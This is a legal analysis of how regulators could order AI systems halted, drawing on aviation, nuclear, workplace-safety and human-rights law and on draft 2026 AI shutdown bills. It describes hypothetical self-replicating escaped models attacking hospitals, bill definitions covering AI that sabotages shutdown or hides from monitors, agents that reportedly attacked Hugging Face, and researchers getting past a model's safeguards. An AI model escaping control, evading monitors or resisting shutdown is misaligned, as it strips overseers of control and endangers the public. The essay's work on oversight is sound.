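A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The FAA at first continued to vouch for the aircraft, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports that the EU's regulator and at least 42 other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did.

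The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking of the flight. These revealed "some similarities" between the crashes and raised "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA did not claim to know the cause, or even that the crashes probably shared one. Both crashed planes were 737-8s, but the FAA also grounded the 737-9 because its design was nearly identical.

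The order barred passenger flights, and planes already in the air could land but not take off again. Airlines could still get permits to fly without passengers for testing, repair or storage. An order halting an AI model could similarly let the developer's engineers keep working on it offline. The June 2026 order against Anthropic instead cut off the company's foreign employees.

The grounding had no end date. Anyone with a substantial interest in it had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The FAA lifted the grounding after 20 months in its *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020), but each plane still had to meet new requirements before it could fly.

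The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that a broad power to ground aircraft does not guarantee a fast decision. In May 2019 the FAA told Congress, in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response. That principle is reasonable, but dozens of other regulators thought two crashes of a new aircraft within five months were enough to justify grounding it. In 2013, however, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after a series of battery fires that killed nobody.

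### The "adequate evidence" test for nuclear orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and other uses of nuclear material. It can suspend a licence because of a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions". A company can normally challenge a suspension order before it takes effect. But under *Orders*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can suspend the licence immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful.

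The company can then ask an NRC hearing officer to lift the order's immediate effect. It must argue that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) cites a 2005 ruling that adequate evidence is reliable, relevant and substantial "but not preponderant". The NRC's staff therefore don't have to show that their allegation is more likely true than not, and the standard seems close to probable cause.

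To make the order immediate, the staff must also show either that the violation was wilful or that the risk to the public requires immediate action. Under the same rule for AI, proof of unauthorised copying would not by itself justify an immediate order. The official would also need evidence that the company had wilfully broken a rule or that waiting for a hearing was too dangerous.

The NRC divides the burden of proof sensibly. The company must first produce evidence against the order, but the staff must persuade the hearing officer that the order is justified. The staff have five days to reply, and the officer generally decides within 15 days. The order stays in force throughout, and a company that wins must still wait for the commissioners who run the NRC to confirm the decision. That is hard on a company shut down by mistake, especially because the hearing officer belongs to the same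 agency.

Since 1991 the NRC has also been able to order people who hold no licence to comply with its decisions. In 2006 it barred David Geisen, a former employee of an Ohio nuclear plant, from the industry for five years, with immediate effect. It accused him of helping to submit information he knew was inaccurate. An AI statute would similarly need to cover companies that aren't AI developers, because one of them may be hosting an escaped model.

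### The rusty stairs on a North Sea platform

In Britain, a health and safety inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which orders a company to stop a dangerous activity until it has fixed the problem. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the inspector need only be "of the opinion" that the activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector can act even if the injury is not imminent and the company has not broken the law. The notice can take effect immediately, and ignoring it is a crime.

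The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can suspend the notice during the case but does not have to. Courts disagreed about whether the tribunal could consider evidence that emerged after the inspector's decision, until the UK Supreme Court settled the question in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018).

In April 2013 inspectors visited a Chevron platform in the North Sea and found corrosion on the stairs and metal walkways leading to its helicopter deck. They thought someone could fall through, so they served a notice. Chevron removed the metal and had it tested. Every piece passed the British strength standard except a panel that an inspector had damaged with a fire axe.

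The inspector argued that the tribunal should consider only what he knew or should have known at the time. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal had taken that approach, because an inspector may rightly fear a danger that later turns out not to exist. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Lady Black reasoned that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal must decide whether the risk existed when he served the notice, and it can use later evidence to do so.

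This differs from the usual judicial review of a minister's decision, in which a mistaken order can stand if the minister had good reasons when making it. Gunnyeon (2018) notes in *HSE appeals* that companies had previously found prohibition notices hard to overturn even when they could show there had been no risk.

Lady Black thought the ruling could make inspectors more willing to act, not more cautious, because they would know that a tribunal can correct a mistake. She also stressed that losing an appeal is no criticism of the inspector. A company that breaks the notice before the tribunal cancels it still commits a crime, even if it later wins its appeal.

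*Chevron* would suit AI in one respect, because a developer can preserve a model's weights and have independent experts test the same version later, much as Chevron did with its stairs. But AI models have no equivalent of the agreed strength test for steel. A model may pass a set of tests only because the testers did not find the dangerous behaviour.

### Why US law allows the hearing to come afterwards

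The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means giving the owner a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies.

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), city officials wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company replied that the poultry was sound and would keep in cold storage for three months, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could destroy the poultry without a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food was unfit.

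The city had also stopped the company's whole business until it handed over the barrels. This seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible" to the Court. An official who closed an entire data centre to make its owner surrender one model might face the same criticism.

The company's lawyers had a good argument that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence of its condition. That argument is even stronger for AI, because an official can suspend a model without deleting it. If she deletes the only copy of its weights, the developer may never be able to prove that the model was safe.

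The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), under a separate law on surface mining. That law let officials immediately stop an operation that endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. Congress had wanted to prevent disasters like the 1972 collapse of a coal-waste dam in West Virginia, which killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless.

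A lower court had blocked these orders because it thought their criteria were too subjective, noting that inspectors had issued one company three orders that were later overturned. The Supreme Court disagreed and treated the reversals as evidence that the review system worked. It also accepted a five-day limit for deciding whether to suspend an order, which the lower court had wanted to cut to 24 hours. However, it warned that a pattern of arbitrary orders might lead to a different ruling.

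*Hodel* makes it hard to challenge a well-drafted AI halt law on constitutional grounds. But the Court quoted an earlier ruling that a hearing after the order is enough "where only property rights are concerned". A developer's one good reply would be that shutting down a chatbot also restricts speech, which may require stronger protection.

For less clear cases, courts use the balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a full hearing. The Court found the procedure adequate, partly because he could respond in writing beforehand and would receive the missed benefits if he won.

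A developer would probably not recover its lost sales, so its interest in an early hearing is in that respect stronger than Eldridge's. The developer also knows its model better than the government does, so an hour's discussion could prevent a serious mistake. An hour may be too long if an attack is already under way, but when officials are only worried about a newly reported flaw, they should usually explain their evidence and hear the developer's answer before issuing an order.

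### What would transfer to AI

| Order | Trigger | How sure the official must be | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mine withdrawal | Imminent danger of death or serious physical harm | The inspector "finds" it | 30 days to apply, with no temporary relief |
| FAA emergency order | An air safety emergency requiring immediate action | The FAA's head "determines" it | 60 days to petition a federal appeals court |
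| Immediate NRC order | A violation or hazard, plus wilfulness or urgency | Adequate evidence | A decision on immediate effect, generally within 15 days |
| British prohibition notice | Risk of serious personal injury | The inspector is "of the opinion" | 21 days to appeal to a tribunal, which can suspend the notice |

Only the NRC's test specifies how strong the evidence must be. An AI statute could combine it with the *Chevron* approach. A judge outside the agency would decide within 15 days whether the official had adequate evidence of danger and urgency. A tribunal would later use all the evidence to decide whether the model had been dangerous. Both steps are necessary because Chevron's test report came 11 months after the notice, and a developer may have replaced its model by then.

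These powers also depend on direct inspection and licensing, which AI regulators mostly lack. A mine inspector can go underground and look at the roof, while an AI official may see only the logs that a developer provides. The NRC and the FAA can threaten a company's licence, but most AI developers don't need one to operate, and a fine may worry them much less than losing the right to operate would.

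AI regulators also have less experience to draw on. The FAA could compare two crashes of almost identical planes and use decades of knowledge about how aircraft fail. AI regulators have few comparable accidents to study, and a developer may change its model between incidents. Regulators would therefore have to rely more on capability tests and reports of near misses.

Evacuating a mine protects the miners and grounding a plane prevents it from crashing, but suspending an AI developer's service may do nothing about a copy of the system that has already escaped the developer's control.

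### The replication case under these powers

Suppose a legislature gave an AI regulator all four powers. In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. An official might be unable to "find" an imminent danger, as a mine inspector must. The British test is easier to meet, because she could honestly believe, based on the disputed logs, that there is a risk of serious injury. If investigators later proved that the logs were faulty and no copy existed, a tribunal following *Chevron* would cancel her notice to the hosting company, even though she had acted reasonably.

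The outcome under the nuclear test is harder to predict. In the first section's example, there is a 60 per cent chance that the copy exists, which is enough to meet the "adequate evidence" standard. But unless the hosting company had wilfully broken a rule, she would also need adequate evidence that disconnecting the servers could not wait for a hearing. Tests showing that the model can spread quickly would help her establish this.

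In stage two, investigators have confirmed that the copy exists, but it has done no damage. Under the mining definition, the danger is imminent if the copy could attack a hospital within two weeks and engineers need three weeks to remove it from every server. The regulator could then order the hosting companies to disconnect the copy, if the law covers companies without an AI licence, as the NRC's rule would.

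By stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. The threat to patients would satisfy every trigger except the aviation one, which the legislature would have to rewrite for AI. If the copy disrupted only payments, the British and mining triggers might not apply, because they require a risk of physical harm.

The British power might be available today. The Health and Safety at Work Act also protects people who do not work for the company, so an inspector could argue that a British hosting company was endangering patients by running the copy. This would be a novel use of a law better known for dealing with hazards like unsafe machinery, and the inspector would need technical help to identify the right servers.

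## Necessity and proportionality under the European Convention on Human Rights

A British inspector who orders a hosting company to disconnect a model must respect the European Convention on Human Rights, as must every public authority in the 46 countries that are bound by it. The Convention limits how officials use their powers under national law, but doesn't itself give them the power to halt anything. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints once national courts have dealt with them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar tests for orders by EU institutions.

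A government can also make a derogation, a formal suspension of some of its Convention duties during a public emergency. It probably doesn't need to do this before ordering a dangerous AI system halted, because the rights that a halt order affects already allow for limits in the public interest.

### Whose rights a halt order affects

The developer's main claim rests on the right to property, which the Convention protects for companies as well as people. Suspending a model controls how the developer uses its property, and a state can often do this without paying compensation. Deleting the only copy of the weights would take the property away, and the state would normally have to compensate the developer. The hosting company has the same protection for its servers.

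Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the right to receive information. Whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's expression is unsettled. Users can more easily claim a right to receive the answers, but the Strasbourg court does not let every user complain. In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014) it rejected a complaint from a man who had lost access to two music websites, since he could find music elsewhere. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) it let three law academics complain about the blocking of YouTube, which they used for their work and could not easily replace. By analogy, a scientist who had built her research around one model would have a better case than a casual user who could switch to another chatbot.

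A state may limit property and expression without derogating if the measure has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate purpose such as public safety, and is proportionate. The right to liberty is less flexible because Article 5 lists the only permitted grounds for detention, which is why most of the leading cases on derogation are about detention.

The Convention can also require a government to act. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people after experts had warned the authorities. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life. A government might face a similar claim if it ignored good evidence of a coming attack on hospitals, or if its halt order cut off an AI service that a hospital relied on and officials had made no arrangements for the patients.

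### The four-step test from Bank Mellat

The usual British test of proportionality comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). On 9 October 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The majority's test, which UK Human Rights Blog (2013) reproduces, has four steps:

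1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the objective?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Given all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Protecting hospitals from an attack easily passes the first step. An order suspending a developer's service would fail the second if its only purpose was to stop an escaped copy. At the third step, the official has to consider milder options, such as a better filter or disconnecting a single customer's servers. Lord Reed, who dissented from the result, added that a milder option counts only if it would not unacceptably compromise the objective. An official therefore need not try a filter that attackers could bypass within minutes.

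The Supreme Court set aside the Treasury's direction. The justices held by five votes to four that it was disproportionate, because the Treasury had not adequately explained why it singled out one bank when others presented a similar risk. They also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have warned the bank and let it respond before issuing the direction.

A developer could use the first holding if officials halted its model and left equally capable ones online. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the American order of June 2026. To answer such a complaint, officials would need to identify a relevant difference between the models, such as evidence that only the halted one had copied itself. The narrow vote suggests a government with a somewhat better explanation than the Treasury's might win. The second holding matters less in a real emergency, when there may be no time to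 warn the developer.

Judges applying this test examine an order more closely than if they asked only whether a reasonable minister could have made it. They still leave ministers some room to forecast security risks, as the House of Lords did in *Rehman*. British emergency regulations must also meet a separate statutory requirement of due proportion.

### An emergency that threatens the life of the nation

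Under Article 15, a state may derogate from (depart from) its Convention obligations only in a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Its measures must be "strictly required" by the situation and consistent with its other duties under international law. The state must also inform the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. It can never suspend the ban on torture, and it can suspend the right to life only for deaths from lawful acts of war.

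The Court first applied Article 15 in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Ireland had detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, without trial from July to December 1957. The Court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It found one in Ireland, where a secret army was launching attacks across the border and terrorist activity had risen steadily since autumn 1956.

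The Court then accepted detention without trial as strictly required. The IRA's secrecy and the fear it created had made it very hard to gather enough evidence for convictions. The Court thought that sealing the border instead would have hurt the population far too much. It also relied on safeguards. The Irish parliament could end the powers at any time, and detainees could take their cases to a commission that included two judges.

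*Lawless* shows that a measure aimed at a few people can be more proportionate than one that affects everybody, even if it is harsher on those few. A government could make the same argument for seizing one company's servers instead of cutting a region's internet connections.

Greece lost its case. Army officers seized power there on 21 April 1967 and suspended constitutional rights, citing a Communist threat, a political crisis and public disorder. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before they reached the Court and had no connection with the EU's Commission. A panel of its members reported in October 1969. The panel's report, the European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case*, builds on *Lawless* to give a public emergency four features:

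- It is actual or imminent.
- Its effects involve the whole nation.
- It threatens the continuance of the community's organised life.
- The restrictions that the Convention normally allows for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The word "imminent" comes from the French text of *Lawless*, which is the authentic version. The English text omits it.

The panel placed the burden of proof on the Greek government and found its evidence thin. The Communists' hidden weapons were few and of poor quality. Of 23 strikes on the government's list, eight had lasted four hours or less and only two had lasted more than two days. Police had cleared occupied university buildings in Salonica within minutes, without help from the army. Because the government had full access to secret files and still produced so little, the panel took this as a sign that no armed takeover had been expected.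 The full Commission also concluded that there had been no emergency.

The panel's reasoning about secret files would count against a government that had obtained all of a developer's logs and still could not identify a serious threat, but it would be unfair to use it against a government if the developer had withheld the logs.

Later judgments have made the test easier to meet. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that a crisis in one region can be enough, and that a state does not have to wait for disaster before derogating. Judges look mainly at the facts known when the state derogated, though they may consider later information. They give national authorities wide discretion to decide whether an emergency exists, but in 2021 the Court held that Armenia had not shown that post-election protests in its capital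 threatened the life of the nation.

### Accepting the emergency but rejecting the measure

Courts are usually much more willing to question what a government did than whether it faced an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. The resulting case is usually called the Belmarsh case, after the London prison where several of them were held.

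In 2004 the House of Lords ruled for the detainees by eight votes to one. Lord Hoffmann, who had argued in *Rehman* for deference to ministers, was the only judge who denied that an emergency existed. He wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these". The rest of the majority accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention disproportionate and discriminatory. The law did not allow the detention of British suspects, who could be just as dangerous, and it let foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, where they might continue plotting.

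In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court agreed with the House of Lords that detaining only foreign terrorism suspects without trial was disproportionate, because it discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and nationals. A European government that barred only foreigners from using a model, as the June 2026 order did, would have to explain why foreigners were more dangerous than its own nationals.

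*Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) concerned how long a state can act without a judge. The Court accepted that terrorism in south-east Turkey was an emergency, but ruled that Turkey had still held Zeki Aksoy too long, at least 14 days, without bringing him before a judge. In 1993 it had accepted detention of up to seven days in Northern Ireland, where suspects had better safeguards, including access to a lawyer. The two rulings show that an early review by a judge makes an emergency measure easier to defend. Their time periods are not limits for halt orders, because a company whose model is offline suffers much less than a prisoner held in secret.

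In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018), the Court accepted that the attempted coup of July 2016 was an emergency. But it held that the emergency did not strictly require Turkey to detain Altan, an economist and journalist jailed largely because of his published views. The Court also warned that governments must not use an emergency as a pretext for limiting political debate. A government that shut down a chatbot soon after its answers embarrassed ministers would therefore need good evidence of some other danger.

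A measure must also respond to the emergency the state has declared. France derogated after terrorist attacks in 2015, then used its emergency law to impose home curfews on two people it suspected of planning violence at a climate summit. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme* (2025) reports that, in one of the two cases, France had not shown that the curfew was part of its fight against terrorism. Similarly, a government that derogated because of one escaped model could not rely on that derogation to suspend an unrelated model.

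### What the Covid-19 cases settled

Ten states derogated during the Covid-19 pandemic, but most states, including the United Kingdom, imposed lockdowns without doing so. The Strasbourg court has said little about whether the derogations were valid. In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), a man complained that Romania's lockdown had violated his right to liberty. The court held that the lockdown was not a detention, so it did not need to consider Romania's derogation, which concerned freedom of movement.

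Spain did not derogate from the Convention, but in 2024 the Court still upheld its ban on a trade union's May 2020 car procession under the ordinary limits on freedom of assembly. If those limits can justify banning a protest, they can probably justify briefly suspending a software service.

Some lawyers think governments should have derogated anyway. Alan Greene argued on the blog Strasbourg Observers in April 2020 that emergency powers can protect the legal order as well as threaten it. A derogation makes clear that a measure is exceptional, which may discourage judges from accepting similar restrictions in normal times. But *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* argues that states misuse Article 15 by derogating for long periods over entrenched emergencies. The Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. For AI, a short halt order under the Convention's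 ordinary limits on rights seems safer than a derogation that could last for years.

### Website blocking and the closure of a data centre

The rulings on internet blocking are the nearest the Court has come to judging a shutdown that affects innocent users. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered the blocking of a website hosted on Google Sites that was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The telecommunications authority said it could block the website only by blocking all of Google Sites. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic website, which was hosted on the same service.

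In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) the Court found a violation of Article 10. Turkish law did not authorise such a broad block, and there was no sign that anyone had told Google it was hosting illegal content. The Turkish judges had also failed to consider a narrower measure or the effect on other users.

Russia made a similar mistake in 2012, when it blocked an IP address because one of the many websites using it carried folk tales about cannabis. The block also cut off Vladimir Kharitonov's site, which carried news about electronic publishing. The Court ruled for him in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020). Russian law did not require officials to check who else used an address or to notify those people, and the Russian courts had not weighed the harm to him.

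Like a shared internet address, a data centre serves many unrelated customers. Suppose 300 customers rent servers in one building, and an escaped model is running on one customer's machines. Under these rulings, an official should first ask the operator whether it can isolate those machines. If it can, closing the building would be very hard to justify. If it can't, the official needs a law that clearly allows closing the whole building, and the other 299 customers need a way to challenge the closure.

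The government could reply that insults and folk tales endangered nobody, while an AI system attacking hospitals could kill people. That is a good reason to allow a wider order. If the copy kept moving between machines faster than engineers could find it, closing the building for a few hours might be proportionate. The order would become harder to defend once engineers had found the machines running the copy and could safely reconnect everyone else.

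But the danger would not make up for the lack of a legal basis, which was central to both judgments. Section 132 of Britain's Communications Act allows the narrow option that officials in Turkey and Russia ignored. It may not cover a whole data centre, though, and a customer who lost service would probably make that objection first.

### The replication case under the Convention

In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. Derogation would almost certainly be unavailable, because disputed logs are not a crisis affecting the whole population and officials have not yet found ordinary measures inadequate. It would also be unnecessary, because an order to preserve records, or to disconnect a few suspect servers for two days, places only a modest limit on property, which credible engineers' reports could justify. Suspending the developer's public service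 would probably fail the second step of the *Bank Mellat* test.

By stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy, but it has done no damage. Derogation might be available if tests showed that the copy could soon disable hospitals and payments across the country, because a state need not wait for the disaster. An inactive copy on one server in Manchester would not be enough. Either way, the government can act without derogating, because the developer has little legitimate interest in keeping an unauthorised copy running and the hosting company would lose only the use of a few machines. Suspending the original model would require evidence that it might escape again and that the developer could not prevent this by milder means.

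In stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. If the disruption is widespread, it threatens the community's organised life and the government could probably derogate. Disruption at two hospitals would not meet the test. The government could still isolate the copy, and even close a data centre for a few hours, under the limits the Convention ordinarily allows on the rights to property and expression. It would need to derogate only for much harsher measures, such as detaining a developer's engineers without charge.

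Derogating would also be of limited help to the government. Judges deciding whether a measure was strictly required would still ask whether ordinary law was enough and whether the measure was proportionate. A British minister would have to designate the derogation under the Human Rights Act before British courts could take it into account. The derogation would cover only the territory it named, so it would not help the government halt copies of the system on foreign servers.

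## Bills that would let governments order an AI shutdown

A judge reviewing a halt order will look first for a law that clearly allows it. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London drafted such laws for AI, and California's government recommended one. The proposals differ most in what must have gone wrong before an official may act. Most of them give officials more control over developers and large data centres than over a copy of an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

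### What counts as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. U.S. Congress records list it as H.R. 9917. An order under the bill requires a "covered incident", and the U.S. Congress draft recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down
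- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The draft's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, subverts its monitoring, or gains access to its own weights without permission.

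Only the second kind of incident has to harm someone. California's reporting law, by contrast, counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The American bill's damage threshold is also a tenth of California's threshold for a catastrophe.

The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to cover trivial events. Suppose a company tells an AI sales agent to keep customers satisfied, and the agent starts giving unauthorised refunds. The agent is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so the government could order the developer to act. The bill relies on its proportionality requirement to prevent an excessive order.

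The first kind of incident covers interference with a shutdown by anyone, so a hacker who blocked the instruction or an employee who ignored it could trigger an order. This is sensible because the system is still running in either case.

The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as an online service, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. This leaves out a laboratory that has built a very powerful model but barely begun to sell it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards.

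### An incident that "has occurred"

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill's supporters describe a wider power. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

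The draft mentions a "credible risk" only in the part about the technical controls that companies must maintain. The Secretary could not order a model shut down unless a covered incident had already happened, even if the Secretary was certain that the model would attack a power station the next day.

This gap is smaller than it first appears, because several covered incidents are warning signs. If the model had hidden its plans from its monitors, the Secretary could act before the attack. The gap is more serious for misuse, because if a model openly follows a terrorist's instructions, there may be no covered incident until ten people have died.

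The bill does not state a standard of proof. Companies would challenge orders in the D.C. Circuit, which accepted in September 2026 that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" what Anthropic might do. That reasoning would help the government less here, because the Secretary must determine that something has happened, and reasonably fearing that it will happen would not be enough. Congress could set a standard by requiring reasonable grounds for a short suspension and stronger evidence to extend it.

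### Appeals and penalties

The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, such as suspending one account, cutting off every user or shutting the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify the company's compliance themselves.

Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the company files at that deadline, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to decide, and the petition counts as denied if the Secretary doesn't respond by then. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, so the company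 would probably have to ask the judges to suspend the order while they review it.

The official who issued the order therefore also decides the first appeal. The order has no expiry date. The Secretary must report it to Congress, but the bill does not specify when.

A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, 30 days of penalties would total $600 million, which is more than the annual revenue at which the bill begins to cover a company. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

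An exception for technical defects could undermine these penalties. A violation caused by a defect does not count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The exception also applies to shutdown orders, so a company whose off switch failed in an emergency might owe nothing if it repaired the switch four weeks later. Congress should limit the exception to violations that do not prevent a shutdown.

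### Whether the incidents behind the bill would qualify

The office of Congressman Ted Lieu cites the Hugging Face breach and the June 2026 order against Anthropic as reasons for the bill. It is doubtful whether either event would have justified an order under the bill.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing a goal that OpenAI did not intend, which fits the definition of loss of control. One of the models was unreleased, but this does not seem to matter if the company already sells another system that meets the bill's thresholds. However, the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a hacking test.

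The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not limit to controlled environments. The government has the better argument, since the exclusion exists to protect safe experiments and the sponsors wrote the bill partly in response to this breach. But the Secretary should not have to settle that dispute during an attack. Congress could avoid it by ending the exclusion as soon as a system leaves its authorised test environment, as the sample replication definition does.

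The June order is harder to fit into the bill. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody died, and the model did not resist a shutdown or hide anything. It did what the researchers asked. The government might argue that the model disobeyed Anthropic's instruction to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic could reply that the model had no goal of its own and Amazon was running a structured test. The Commerce Department might therefore still have had to rely on export law.

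### The British last-resort clause

Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 as an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), eleven other MPs supported it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. Westminster Brief records that MPs debated it with other amendments on 16 June. The bill went to the House of Lords the next day without the clause.

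The clause would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system. Even if the clause passed, no minister could order a shutdown until ministers had made the regulations.

The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a network or information system covered by the bill has been compromised, that the use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

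The minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that there is a reasonable likelihood of disaster. "Reasonable likelihood" probably means less than 50 per cent, but the clause does not specify how much less. Unlike the American bill, the clause requires the minister to consider future harm as well as a past event, so an unauthorised refund would not be enough on its own.

Some of the clause's safeguards and penalties do not apply to the shutdown direction itself. The clause makes it an offence to ignore requirements about preparation and restarting, such as installing the necessary equipment, holding emergency exercises and reporting on an incident before reopening. If the minister reasonably believes that someone is committing, has committed or may be about to commit this offence, the minister may close premises or turn systems off. Companies then have an express right to apply to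 the High Court, which can cancel the requirements or order compensation. On this wording, a company given an ordinary shutdown direction would have no such express right, and disobeying the direction would not clearly be an offence. Ministers could correct both problems in the regulations.

The rules on restarting are a strength because they give a data centre's owner some idea of what it must do. The data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it resumed operations. The minister would also have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. However, neither House would need to approve the shutdown, which would have no fixed end date.

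### The Lords amendments

Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. LBC dates it to September, but UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 26 August, already includes it. The revised clause also places duties on companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and sets a maximum prison sentence of two years for breaking the rules on preparation and restarting.

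The Lords version also corrects a serious flaw in Sobel's version. Under Sobel's definition, the AI system behind the emergency must be available to many people in Britain or to essential services. An escaped copy might not qualify, even while it was attacking hospitals, because nobody would be offering it to customers. The Lords version adds any AI system "operating from data centres".

The amended clause still lets the minister shut down only a data centre or an AI system deployed on a substantial scale. If the escaped copy is on three machines, the minister would have to argue that the power to shut down the whole data centre includes the power to disconnect those machines. A court would probably accept this, because the narrower order does less harm, but the clause should grant the power expressly.

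UK Parliament also lists a separate proposal by Clement-Jones that would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for frontier systems, inspect the systems, and suspend any that fail the standards. The Institute could suspend a system only if its capabilities pose a "material risk" to the networks behind essential services, but it would not have to wait for an incident. The proposal would also give officials a way to gather evidence before an emergency, which the last-resort clause does not.

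Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding went further in a clause on red lines. AI products covered by the bill would need the institute's approval before anyone could offer them in Britain. Developers would have to show, among other things, that their products cannot resist shutdown or replicate themselves in ways that threaten data. Since some models can already copy themselves in simplified tests, the institute might have to refuse products that have never misbehaved in ordinary use.

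The Lords committee had reached clause 37 of the bill by early September, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). These clauses would be inserted earlier in the bill. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so supporters can propose the clauses again at a later stage.

### The government's own national security directions

Clause 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could be used to stop some AI systems, because it lets the Secretary of State give directions to companies that the bill regulates, including large data centres. According to Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the bill through the Commons committee, the Secretary of State must judge that a compromise of a company's network and information systems, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and the direction must be "necessary and proportionate"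 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026).

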